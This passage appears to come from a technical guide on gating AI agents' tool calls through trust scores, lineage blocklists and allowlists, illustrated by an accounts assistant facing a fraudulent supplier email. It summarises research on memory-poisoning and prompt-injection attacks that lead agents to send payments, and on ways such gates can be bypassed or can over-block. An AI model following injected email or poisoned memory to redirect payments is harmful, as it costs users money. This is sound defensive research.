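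A builder can find this limit before deploying the gate by counting the steps in the longest lineage that a legitimate action needs and calculating its score. If the score falls below the threshold, lowering the threshold is the worst remedy because it also admits items from poor sources. Better remedies are to deduct nothing when ordinary code copies a value exactly, and to start a new lineage when the user confirms the value again. MemLineage's cutoff for a parent's weight is a different quantity because it concerns influence rather than trust.

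### Deriving the limit from costs

The numbers 0.30, 0.60 and 0.85 are design choices. If the score is a probability, the builder can calculate the limit from the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the action is legitimate, H the harm from a false allowance and B the loss from a false denial. Allowing the action has an expected loss of (1 − p)H, and denying it has an expected loss of pB. Allowing is therefore better when

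(1 − p)H < pB, or p > H/(H + B).

If a fraudulent payment would lose €10,000 and stopping a legitimate one costs €100 in late fees and staff time, the limit is 10,000/10,100, or 0.990. If the payment is €50 and stopping a legitimate one still costs €100, the limit falls to 50/150, or 0.333. The gate should then allow some payments that are more likely than not to be fraudulent, because refusing them would cost more on average.

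That second result holds only for a single payment. An attacker who finds a €50 payment that passes can repeat it 200 times and take €10,000. H should include the repetitions the system would permit, or the gate should also cap the total.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same limit for allocating donor kidneys and writes it as 1/(1 + β), where β = B/H. It specifies seven values of β in advance, from 0.1 to 9, giving limits from 0.91 down to 0.10. Trying a range like this is sensible for payments too, because nobody knows the two costs exactly.

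B also depends on timing. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unasked, multiplies the penalty for staying silent by the probability that the user needs the help. Similarly, blocking payment of a monthly fee three weeks before it is due does almost no harm, so the gate can use a stricter threshold then than on the last day.

Most gates can also hold an action for review, so they need two thresholds. *CATWAY* (2026) calculates them for robots that can execute a command, refuse it or ask. Its example assigns a penalty of 20 for executing an unsafe command and 4 for refusing a good one. The penalty for asking is 1 if the command is good and 2 if it is unsafe. If every command is either good or unsafe, the robot should execute when the probability that the command is good is above 0.947, refuse when it is below 0.4, and ask in between.

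Suppose a review costs €5 and the reviewer is always right. The gate should allow the €10,000 payment if its trust score is above 0.9995, deny it if the score is below 0.05, and send it to the reviewer otherwise. For the €50 payment, the threshold for allowing it without review rises from 0.333 to 0.90 because the €5 review is now available.

Reviewers make mistakes, which changes the answer considerably for large payments. If the reviewer misses one fraud in ten, reviewing the €10,000 payment is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.914 and 0.9994. Below that range, missed frauds would cost more than denying the payment.

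An action can pass the simple cost rule and still risk a loss that the operator could not bear. At p = 0.995, the €10,000 payment passes because allowing it has an expected loss of €50 and denying it €99.50, yet one in every 200 such payments would lose the full amount. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) requires an action to keep both the expected loss low and the probability of a serious loss under a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.001, the gate would stop this payment.

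### When a score is not a probability

The cost formula works only with calibrated scores. A score of 0.9 is calibrated if about 90% of the actions that receive it are legitimate. In software that looks for security flaws, uncalibrated scores put the wrong probabilities into the calculation of expected loss (*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, 2026).

MAP-Graph's path trust isn't calibrated in this sense. It comes from fixed constants, and Wang and colleagues say it is not a learned estimate of whether a memory is correct. Its threshold of 0.85, read as a probability, would imply that a false allowance is only 5.7 times as costly as a false denial, but in the €10,000 payment example it is 100 times as costly.

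To calibrate a score, the builder can group past actions by score and count how many in each group were legitimate. This takes a lot of data for high scores. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the actions in a group are harmful, the builder needs about 300 of them, none harmful. A small company may take years to make 300 large payments. Attackers also adapt, so a log from before an attack is a poor guide to the actions that a fraudster will design to score well.

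For large payments, a calculated threshold of 0.990 mainly indicates that no available score is precise enough. A rule that requires specific evidence, such as a confirmed account number, is easier to justify. Scores are more useful when actions are frequent enough to build up calibration data quickly and mistakes cause only small losses.

Calibration can also fail after an upgrade. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) separates two kinds of damage by comparing a threshold kept from an earlier model with one retuned for the new model. If the new model inflates all its scores but still ranks actions correctly, a new threshold repairs the decisions. If it ranks harmful actions above legitimate ones, no threshold can separate them. Anyone who changes the model behind a score should therefore check the ranking before resetting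 the threshold.

### An agent score that falls with each denial

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate whose trust score changes as the agent works. AgentCap issues a short-lived permit for each tool call after checking seven conditions. One is the provenance of sensitive arguments such as a payment's recipient, and another is the agent's trust score t. After a normal outcome, the score moves slightly towards 1, and after an anomaly it drops by a fixed proportion:

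normal: t′ = t + r(1 − t)

anomalous: t′ = t(1 − d)

By default, the score starts at 0.8, with r = 0.01 and d = 0.3. Three anomalies in a row reduce it to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent can no longer make changes after the second anomaly, and the third puts it in a sandbox with no permissions.

Recovery is much slower because each normal outcome closes only 1% of the remaining distance to 1. Climbing from 0.560 back to 0.8 takes 79 normal outcomes, the smallest n for which 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.20. An agent starts at 0.8, and the sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single anomaly in a new session stops all payments.

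AgentCap counts its own denials as anomalies because an agent that is refused repeatedly may be under attack, and the attack should be detected while it is still probing the policy. As a result, one fraudulent email can stop every later payment, even when the gate catches the fraud. For example, the accounts assistant proposes the email payment, and AgentCap correctly refuses it because the recipient comes only from an untrusted email. The assistant's score falls to 0.560. When the assistant proposes the legitimate record payment later that day, AgentCap refuses it because the score is below 0.8. That refusal is another anomaly, so the score falls to about 0.39. If the assistant tries again, it ends up in the sandbox.

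False denials can cause more false denials in this way even without an attacker. Suppose the gate wrongly refuses one payment, and the assistant then completes 40 other actions successfully before each new payment request. The score has recovered only to 0.706 by the next request, so the gate refuses it and the score falls again. The score is 0.661 at the following request and settles at about 0.62 for later ones. The assistant never makes another payment, although all its requests are legitimate. It would recover fully with 79 or more successful actions between payment requests, but would eventually reach the sandbox with 20 or fewer.

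Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings of the starting score, rates and limits, and none blocked a legitimate request. But each trial contained only one such request, so the tests couldn't reveal a series of false denials. Two settings started the agent at 0.6 and 0.7 and still allowed the request, which suggests that the request didn't need a score of 0.8.

With GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 33.23% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack also fell by 7.2 percentage points. These results reflect all seven checks together, so they don't show how much the trust score contributed to either change.

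To avoid a loop of denials, a denial caused only by a low trust score should not lower the score further, and repeated attempts at the same action should count once. If a reviewer finds that a denial was wrong, the system should restore the points. The starting score should also be far enough above the threshold to allow for a mistake. If an agent starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its score for each anomaly, the payment threshold must be 0.56 or lower for the agent to still make payments after one anomaly. A builder who finds that too low should not use the agent's score to decide whether payments go through.

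### Thresholds that change without notice

A threshold in the documentation may not be the one the software uses. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, one decision at a time. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools, and CASCADE screens text for malicious instructions before it reaches them. It combines several checks into one score. According to its documentation, it sends a request to a person at 0.36 and denies it at 0.49.

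The audit covered 5,000 requests. In the version without a language model as reviewer, the threshold denied 24 of the first 48 requests and none of the remaining 4,952. Twelve of the denied texts reappeared word for word, and CASCADE sent the later copies to human review. The other twelve had no copies.

The cause was a component that adjusted the thresholds and supplied different limits during its 50-request warm-up than it did afterwards. CASCADE had recorded neither these limits nor the combined score, so the records couldn't show the later limit or which of the two settings was intended. Even the review threshold had four candidate values in the released code.

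After the warm-up, all 27 remaining denials came from a check designed for tool outputs, but the software was running it on the first 100 characters of each input. The check was triggered by words such as "password". Of the denied requests, 23 were harmless, including a question about resetting a forgotten password.

The summary statistics showed none of this, and they also depended heavily on how the auditors counted referrals to a person. CASCADE's false-positive rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as alarms and 1.51% if only denials did. It referred 68.5% of all requests to a person, which few organisations could handle.

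Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend recording the score and the threshold behind every decision. It also helps to send the gate identical requests at the start and end of a test, because a different outcome means something inside the gate has changed. If a gate is meant to adapt, as AgentCap is, the log should list the earlier events that changed the score.

### From scores to permissions

Some designs use a score to decide which tools an agent may use at all. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes one that gives every agent a score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%. The score places the agent in one of four tiers.

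| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in testing. To move up, an agent must spend the whole 50-action window with its score above the promotion limit, which is five points above the bottom of the next tier. An agent needs 76 to enter T3 but stays there until its score falls below 71, which prevents it from switching back and forth at the boundary. The system demotes an agent immediately if it detects an injection or the agent's safety score falls below a separate minimum.

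A separate minimum for the safety score is essential. Without one, an agent with a safety score of zero and perfect scores for everything else would have a total of 80, enough for T3. Human rejections also have little effect on the total. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposals, AWS caps its safety score at 70, which takes only six points off the total. An otherwise perfect agent would have 94 and stay in T4 unless the safety minimum was above 70.

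When one agent delegates to another, AWS applies the lowest tier in the chain, so an agent on probation can't gain access by asking a trusted one to act for it. The gateway enforces the tiers outside the agent's process and hides tools that the current tier forbids. AWS presents this as a pattern to adapt and gives no measurements of how many harmful or legitimate actions it stops.

Tiers are a reasonable way to introduce a new agent, because they limit the damage while the operator learns how reliable it is. But they can't replace a check on each action's sources. An accounts assistant could reach T4 through months of correct payments and still have that good record on the day it read the fraudster's email.

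## Blocking actions by lineage

A lineage blocklist denies an action if any ancestor of the action is on the list, however trustworthy the other sources are, because it checks sources without scoring them.

### The rule and the search

For an action a, let Anc(a) be the set of its ancestors and B the set of listed items. The rule is:

deny a if Anc(a) ∩ B ≠ ∅

The gate can apply it with a standard graph search:

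1. Make a queue of the stored items that support the action's arguments.
2. Take the next item from the queue. If the item or its source is on the list, deny the action and log the path that led there.
3. Otherwise, mark the item as visited and add its unvisited parents to the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty, then pass the action to any other checks.

The gate marks each item it visits, so it reads an email only once even if thirty notes lead back to it. The search time therefore grows with the number of items and links, not with the number of paths between them.

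When inbound email is on the blocklist, the search stops the email payment and lets the record payment through. If a parent's record is missing, the gate should also deny the action. Otherwise, anyone who can delete a record can get past the blocklist.

If every record already includes its original sources, the gate can compare them with the blocklist without searching the lineage. It still needs that search to block an intermediate record, such as a faulty summary.

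### What to put on the list

A blocklist entry can cover a single source, such as one supplier's mailbox or one web domain, or a whole class, such as all inbound email or everything labeled "external". Blocking a single source causes few false denials, but an attacker can get around it by using a new address. Blocking a class is harder to evade but stops much more legitimate work.

A third kind of entry is a revoked item, which the system accepted and somebody later withdrew. This could be a supplier record that turned out to be wrong, or every email from a mailbox after the date of a break-in.

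Each entry should also specify which actions it applies to. An email is an acceptable source for a reminder to call the supplier, but not for an account number. MemLineage applies its lineage check only to sensitive tools, such as those that transfer money, write files or send data out, so the agent can still use an external document to answer a question.

### Revoking a source

Suppose the accounts team discovers in June that a fraudster has had access to a supplier's mailbox since April. One blocklist entry covers every email sent from the mailbox since then, every note the assistant made from those emails, and every summary it made from the notes. The gate checks the lineage of each new action for the mailbox, so nobody has to find the affected emails, notes and summaries.

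This works only if the system checks for revocation when it uses an item. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for agents by giving each one an outdated company policy and its replacement. None enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the old policy was invalid, one recorded it but hid the status from the application, and others returned the old policy even though it was marked invalid. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

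A blocklist of outside sources would not have helped, because the old policy came from the organisation itself. Shen and colleagues therefore put a guard between the agent and its memory to check whether each record is valid when the agent reads it. The guard can withhold a revoked record only if the memory system exposes the record's status or the old policy visibly conflicts with the new one.

Only an authorised, explicit event should revoke an item. Wang and colleagues follow this principle in MAP-Graph, which doesn't treat a later message as a revocation just because it contradicts an earlier memory. If it did, a fraudster could revoke a genuine supplier record by emailing a different account number.

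The plain rule can also block too much. Suppose a note contains the supplier's postal address, which appears in both an email and the confirmed supplier record. When the team revokes the mailbox, the gate blocks the note, although the record alone would support it. To avoid this, the system can store alternative support sets S₁ to Sₘ with each item, each of which is sufficient by itself. If D is the set of revoked sources, the item remains valid when

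Sᵢ ∩ D = ∅ for at least one i.

The address survives because it has two support sets, {email} and {record}. A summary that combines an emailed amount with an account number from the record does not survive, because its only support set is {email, record}. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses a similar structure, in which every alternative includes its original sources.

The difficulty is getting the support sets right. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a language model build a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts and summaries) from 300 cancer research abstracts. Journals had retracted 61 of the papers. Before any clean-up, 32.2% of searches returned something that depended on the retracted papers and no longer held up. Deleting only the facts taken directly from those papers, as existing systems do, reduced the figure to 28.0%.

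The model also listed the support sets for everything it added to the graph. To check them, Choudhary removed the revoked evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. In two kinds of revocation, the support sets for decisions that two names meant the same thing were right 68% and 85% of the time. For summaries, the figures were only 33% and 36%, and every error kept a summary that should have been removed. The samples were small, with 7 to 29 items each. When the model listed support for each sentence separately, the figures for summaries rose to 100% and 88%.

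A gate that relied on a wrong support set would allow an action it should block. For payments, the gate should therefore ignore alternatives that rest only on a model's output. An alternative that ordinary code has verified, such as an exact match with a confirmed supplier record, is much safer.

An item that loses some of its support can still be kept. *PACMI* (2026) marks memories as active, needing verification, historical only or superseded. It excludes from retrieval any memory it has invalidated through a "derived from" link. The intermediate states help an accounts assistant, which may need an old account number to explain a past payment but must not use it for a new one.

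Revocation can't undo payments already sent. The team can find them by tracing everything derived from the mailbox, and should do so as soon as it adds the entry.

### How far an untrusted label travels in MemLineage

MemLineage doesn't search the whole lineage for each action. When the agent writes an entry c, it calculates the entry's trust level from its parents:

trust(c) = max over parents p of { trust(p) if w(p, c) > τ, otherwise 0 }

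Here w(p, c) is the weight of parent p, and τ is the cutoff. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so the maximum picks the least trusted parent that had enough influence. The gate refuses a sensitive action if the entry supporting it is at level 2 or 3.

Lowering τ makes the gate stricter, because more parents count. This is easy to get wrong, because lowering a trust-score threshold has the opposite effect.

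Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label reaches the end of a path if every link along it has a weight above τ. A single link with a weight of τ or less is enough to stop the label. If the entry after that link has no other untrusted parent, it counts as trusted, and so does anything the agent later derives from it alone.

To show how this depends on the length of the path, they assume that the judge, the model that estimates the weights, becomes less confident with each step. The weight of the last link in a path of K steps is

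w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

The last link has the lowest weight, so the label survives only if w_K is above τ.

| K | w_K | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.20 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0.630 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |

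Ouyang and Hou recommend a τ of at most 0.10 for paths of up to five steps, although any value below 0.216 would work under the formula. They tested 0.10 and 0.30 but nothing in between, so 0.10 was the highest tested value that kept the label for five steps. It also leaves some margin, since the label lasts until the eighth step at 0.10 but disappears at the sixth at 0.20.

The paper's claim that a τ of 0.30 "blocks the chain" at five steps can mislead a reader. This value blocks only the label, so the gate treats the entry as trusted and lets the harmful action run.

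The falling weights are assumed, not measured from a real judge. If each note only summarizes the previous one, a good judge should give every link a weight close to 1, and the label would survive at almost any τ. The weights would fall if each rewrite mixed in other material. The coarse method gives every logged parent a weight of 1, so the label survives at any τ below 1, and a builder doesn't need to know the length of the path.

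### What the attack tests found

Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage against three attacks on an agent's memory. In the first, modelled on the earlier AgentPoison attack, the attacker writes a harmful entry under a key the system doesn't recognise. In the second, modelled on MemoryGraft, the harmful entry arrives through a normal channel, such as a tool's output, and the system stores it under the agent's own key. In the third, the "sleeper" attack, the attacker controls only an outside document, and the agent's summary of it becomes the harmful entry.

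| Defence | Unrecognised key | Agent's key | Sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Attack fails | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| MemLineage | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack fails |

A script supplied the attacker's text and the agent's responses, and every link had a weight of 1, so each result in the table is one fixed outcome, not a success rate. The test confirms that the gate works as designed when the lineage is complete, but it doesn't measure how often a real model would fall for the attack or how often the lineage would have gaps.

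Real models often did not carry out the attack. In Ouyang and Hou's two-session test, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the harmful email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 11% to 47% without the defence and 0% to 16% with it.

The MemLineage evaluation also included six banking cases from AgentDojo, pairing each of three user tasks with two attacks. With the model's normal settings, one of the six attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. The researchers then configured the agent to treat records in tool outputs as trusted instructions, and wrote the attack to look like a ready-made payment command. All six attacks succeeded both with no defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with MemLineage.

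The result shows that the gate can protect an agent that is easy to deceive, but six cases are too few to estimate a success rate for attacks. AgentDojo also keeps no memory between sessions, so the banking test doesn't cover a note that resurfaces three weeks later.

When MemLineage only denied the harmful payments, it stopped the attack, but the agent completed two of the user's six tasks, the same number as with no defence. Removing the untrusted text and asking the model to try again raised this to four, but the gate denied 31 calls along the way because the model kept proposing the same payment.

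MemLineage allowed all four legitimate workflows in the scripted tests, but none of them combined an untrusted ancestor with a sensitive action, which is when a blocklist stops legitimate work.

### Label creep

Label creep is the spread of an untrusted label through derived items until the gate denies most actions. It happens because the union rule never removes a label.

Untrusted labels can spread quickly through an agent's notes. Suppose 10% of the notes are labeled untrusted because they have an untrusted ancestor, and every month the agent replaces all its notes with new ones, each based on five old notes chosen at random. A new note avoids the label only if all five old notes are free of it. After one month, the share of untrusted notes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. After two months, it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. Labels would still spread in a real system, but more slowly, because real consolidation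 merges related notes rather than random ones.

Labels spread even faster when the system labels the model's whole context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measures the downside. Information-flow control means labelling data and enforcing rules about where it may go. In the paper's design, every item has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that limits who may read it. The system can't determine precisely which parts of a prompt influenced the model's answer, so it gives the answer the most restrictive combination of all the labels in the prompt. One untrusted email in the prompt therefore blocks consequential actions, as it would under Biba's low-water mark rule, because the policy allows them only if the call and its arguments are trusted.

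The table gives the percentage of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The basic agent puts every tool result into the model's context. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues propose, hides untrusted results from the model.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent, with policy | FIDES, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
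| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The policy stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues judged to be real, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without it. But it also stopped more than half of the banking tasks and more than three-quarters of the Slack tasks that the agent could otherwise have completed. It had little effect on the travel tasks, because it allowed many of their tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text.

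Some of these denials were intentional. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. A user who wrote the file would still see a false denial, and could avoid it only by labelling the file as trusted.

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by storing untrusted text in variables. When the accounts assistant fetches the supplier's email, the model receives only the variable's name. The context stays trusted, so the assistant can still make the record payment. The assistant can also use a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the email or answer a yes-or-no question about it. If the assistant uses the emailed account number in a payment, that argument is still labelled untrusted, so the gate can refuse the payment.

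A model needs some skill to use variables correctly. Costa and colleagues report that, under the same policy, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are now old, so the gap may be different with newer ones.

### Recovering from a low label

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, explain why an agent can't escape a low label by reading better sources. Their labels combine a set of permitted readers with a trust level. If L₀ is the starting label and aᵢ is the label of the i-th item the agent reads, the agent's current label is

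L = L₀ ∧ a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ … ∧ aₙ.

Combining two labels with ∧ keeps only the readers that both permit and the lower of the two trust levels. Kravchenko and colleagues call this result "collapse" because the whole history reduces to one label. The order of reading makes no difference, and one external email lowers the trust level even if the agent also reads a hundred confirmed records. If the gate blocks a payment because the label is too low, reading more will not unblock it.

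APPA therefore gives the agent other ways to continue:

- **Ruling:** An authority, such as a person or a fixed rule, approves one exact call. The label doesn't change, so the next call needs its own approval.
- **Transformation:** Approved code produces a clean version of the data, for example by removing personal details.
- **Cast:** Approved code assigns a label to data from a tool that nobody has labelled, up to a preset maximum.
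- **Child branch:** A temporary copy of the agent reads the untrusted text and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, a number within set limits, or a choice from a list. The system then discards the copy's context.

When APPA blocks a call, it reports which of these could help. For an emailed invoice, a child branch could return only the amount, so the main agent would never see the rest of the email. For a new bank account, the right choice is a ruling from someone who has called the supplier.

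A fixed format limits what an attacker can send back, but the returned value can still be false. For example, a fraudster's account number has the same format as a legitimate one. Kravchenko and colleagues let the operator decide whether the main agent may trust a returned value, and operators should not allow this for account numbers.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested the recovery methods on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of tasks, compared with 35.0% without the suggested remedies and 56.5% without child branches. No attack succeeded in any of these tests, so the recovery methods increased task completion without weakening the defence in these scenarios. APPA also did better than two configurations of FIDES, but the policies in those configurations left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, so the comparison is weak evidence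 about FIDES itself.

Starting a new task is another way to recover lost permissions. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a Cloudflare design in which certain events, such as reading protected data, remove some of an agent's permissions for the rest of the task. Only a newly authorised task can have them back, and any protected data that moves to the new task keeps its restrictions. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will also deny harmless actions, and suggests using those denials to improve the permissions for future tasks.

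A lineage blocklist can use endorsement, a recorded decision by an authorised party to raise the trust of a particular item. The search then stops at the endorsed item instead of continuing to its sources. If the user calls the supplier and confirms the new account number, the gate can allow the payment even though it first arrived by email.

The endorsement should record how the person checked the value, because replying to the fraudster's email does not verify the account. When the team revokes a mailbox, it should also review every endorsement that relied on a reply from that mailbox.

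### Dividing the work among agents

If one agent reads email and another makes payments, an untrusted label in the first doesn't automatically affect the second. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies how far this separation can reduce label creep. The study used a simulator with no language model, in which tasks consisted of tool calls that depended on each other. Some calls introduced a "sensitive" label, which spread to every agent that received or passed on the data. The labels represented confidentiality, but an untrusted label would spread in the same way.

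They measured utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran in an agent that already had it. This measure is indirect because a real gate would still allow some of those calls.

The main tests used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each and arranged five agents in different networks. Utility loss was nearly always lower in denser networks, where a larger share of the possible direct links between agents exist. The Spearman correlation between loss and density, which compares their rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.96. Loss tended to be higher when agents were more links apart on average, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Both results occur because messages that pass through an intermediate agent leave their label there.

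These correlations come from only nine networks, and they measure how consistent the pattern is, not the size of the differences, which was modest. When four of the 20 calls introduced the label, a star network, in which all messages pass through one central agent, lost about five percentage points more than an ideal network with direct links wherever the task needed them.

Using more agents also reduced the loss, but in densely connected networks the number of links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents helped in every network. These results suggest that the accounts assistant should use a separate agent to read email and link it directly to the payment agent, without a coordinator in between that collects labels from both.

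Even the ideal network lost some utility, because a call that needs labelled data inherits the label wherever it runs. If the payment agent needs the amount from an emailed invoice, the untrusted label comes with the amount. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent label creep, and that agents also need a safe way to remove labels.

### What a blocklist misses

A blocklist allows anything that nobody has listed. A fraudster who loses access to one mailbox can register a new domain and try again the same day. If the company connects the assistant to a new chat service and forgets to update the list, every message from that service can support a payment. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to deny access by default for this reason.

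Listing whole classes of sources narrows this gap. But a list that covers every class except a few approved ones, and treats unknown sources as blocked, is in effect an allowlist. Cloudflare's design uses an allowlist for tools, and allows a tool call only if the policy for the current task lists it.

A blocklist is useful even alongside a deny-by-default rule because it can overrule an approval. It would stop the email payment even if another check had accepted the user's request as an approved source.

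A blocklist entry is also the fastest response to a break-in. Suppose the company has approved a supplier's mailbox as a source for invoice amounts, and the supplier reports that someone has broken into it. The team can block the mailbox immediately with one entry, then work out which approvals to change. Once the supplier has secured the mailbox, the team can limit the entry to the dates of the break-in instead of deleting it. This keeps the fraudster's emails blocked and lets new invoices through.

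## Permitting actions by lineage

"Lineage allowlist" can mean two different rules. One requires every source in an action's lineage to be on the list, and the other requires at least one to be. The rules give different results when an action has both trusted and untrusted sources, which is common for an assistant that reads email.

### Every source or any source

Let S(a) be the set of original sources in the lineage of an action a, and let A be the allowlist. The every-source rule is

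allow a if S(a) ≠ ∅ and S(a) ⊆ A

The any-source rule is

allow a if S(a) ∩ A ≠ ∅

Without its first condition, the every-source rule would permit an action with no recorded sources, because the empty set is a subset of any list. Both rules apply only to original sources, not to the assistant's notes in between, because a list that approved the assistant as a source would also approve the assistant's summary of the fraudster's email.

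Suppose the list contains the user's requests and the user's confirmations.

| Payment | Original sources | Every source | Any source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email payment | User's request, supplier's email | Deny | Allow |
| Record payment | User's confirmation | Allow | Allow |
| Record payment with the amount from an emailed invoice | User's confirmation, supplier's email | Deny | Allow |

The any-source rule permits the fraudulent payment because the user did ask the assistant to settle the invoice. Removing requests from the list would block this payment, but a confirmed postal address in the lineage would make it permissible again. The every-source rule blocks both the fraudulent payment and the legitimate one in the last row. Adding email to the list would permit both.

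### Checking each argument separately

The last row shows a payment with a safe account number and an amount from outside. A gate can accept it if each argument has its own list of approved sources. In MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou write such rules for each tool. For example, the recipient of a transfer can come from a trusted bill or a new user request. A to-do item from outside may appear in the model's context, but it can't supply the recipient.

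These argument-level rules allowed nine of the 13 mixed cases described earlier, all of which a whole-context label had blocked. The cases covered bank transfers, emails, file access and calls to web services. In the bank transfers, the gate allowed a payment based on a trusted bill even with an untrusted note nearby. If an attacker had supplied the recipient, or both the recipient and the amount, the gate replaced them with the values from a trusted bill. If only external text supported the payment, the gate refused it.

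Ouyang and Hou also tested replacement on the six AgentDojo banking cases using a live model. When set to trust tool outputs, the agent completed four of the six user tasks. It completed the same number when the untrusted text was removed and it tried again, but the gate denied 31 calls with that method, compared with four with replacement. The trusted values came from the benchmark's correct answers, so a real assistant would need an equivalent source, such as invoice records from the bank's own interface.

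Replacement is also risky for payments. If the supplier really has changed banks, the gate would send the money to the old account. Holding the payment and showing the user both account numbers would be safer.

Even a single argument can have mixed lineage. Suppose a monthly consolidation merges the confirmed supplier record and the fraudster's email into one summary, and the payment takes its account number from that summary. The any-source rule allows the payment because one source is confirmed, even if the number came from the email.

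Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, combines the two rules. The system, CXI, keeps a set Π(f) of everything that influenced an argument f. It accepts a value v only if

- every x ∈ Π(f) may influence f, and
- at least one x ∈ Π(f) authorises v for f.

The operator doesn't allow email to influence account numbers, so the first condition rejects the merged summary. The second condition rejects a payment whose only source is the user's request to settle the invoice. That request is allowed to influence the account number, but it doesn't contain one.

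Influence here includes affecting which value the assistant chooses, as well as supplying the value. Suppose the user has confirmed accounts for two suppliers, and an email leads the assistant to pay the first supplier's invoice into the second supplier's account. Although the account number is genuine and confirmed, CXI counts the email as an influence on the choice and refuses the payment.

Some outside values have to pass the gate, such as the amount on an emailed invoice. CXI uses a typed release for these, in which trusted code checks a value and approves it for one argument only. For example, the code could check the amount against the purchase order. The release would then cover the amount but not the account number.

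### Writing the list by hand

The most direct way to build an allowlist is for the operator to write it. Argument-level rules require an entry for each argument of each tool that can do harm. For the accounts assistant's payment tool, the entries might look like this:

| Argument | Sources that may supply it |
|---|---|
| Payee | The user's request or a confirmed supplier record |
| Account number | A confirmed supplier record |
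| Amount | A confirmed supplier record, or an emailed invoice that matches a purchase order |
| Payment reference | Any source |

The reference can come from any source as long as the bank treats it as plain text. But it could do harm if another agent later reads and acts on it, so CXI treats such text as untrusted again wherever it could lead to another action.

Writing these entries takes a lot of work. Santos-Grueiro audited policies for 24 kinds of action with a total of 149 arguments, 85 of which needed protection. The code that checks values needed 141 tests. The first audit found 18 problems, including policies that accepted approval in ordinary language and others that overlooked content that could change what a tool does. An operator should expect similar mistakes, so the gate should refuse any argument that nobody has classified, as CXI does.

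### Learning the list from past runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) builds the list from an agent's earlier work. Each entry combines a tool, an argument and a value, such as the payment tool, its account-number argument and one particular number. The list covers only arguments whose values change slowly: recipients, accounts, credentials, files and products. It leaves out message texts and web addresses, which are different almost every time.

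The allowlist is the second of three checks. First, a classifier uses the order of the tool calls and the sources of their arguments to allow a call, block it or pass it on as unclear. The allowlist can then approve an unclear call. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's request.

Sequeira and Iqbal describe the allowlist inconsistently. Their text says a value must be on the list and come from a trusted source, but under their formula a value passes if it is on the list or if a known and trusted source contains it.

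| Account number | Both conditions | Either condition |
|---|---|---|
| On the list, from a confirmed record | Allow | Allow |
| On the list, from an email | Send to the judge | Allow |
| New, from a confirmed record | Send to the judge | Allow |
| New, from an email | Send to the judge | Send to the judge |

The second row matters for payments because the entries don't record which supplier an account belongs to. Under the formula, a contractor the company has paid before could email the assistant and redirect another supplier's money to the contractor's own account. The policy should require payments to meet both conditions, and each entry should name the supplier.

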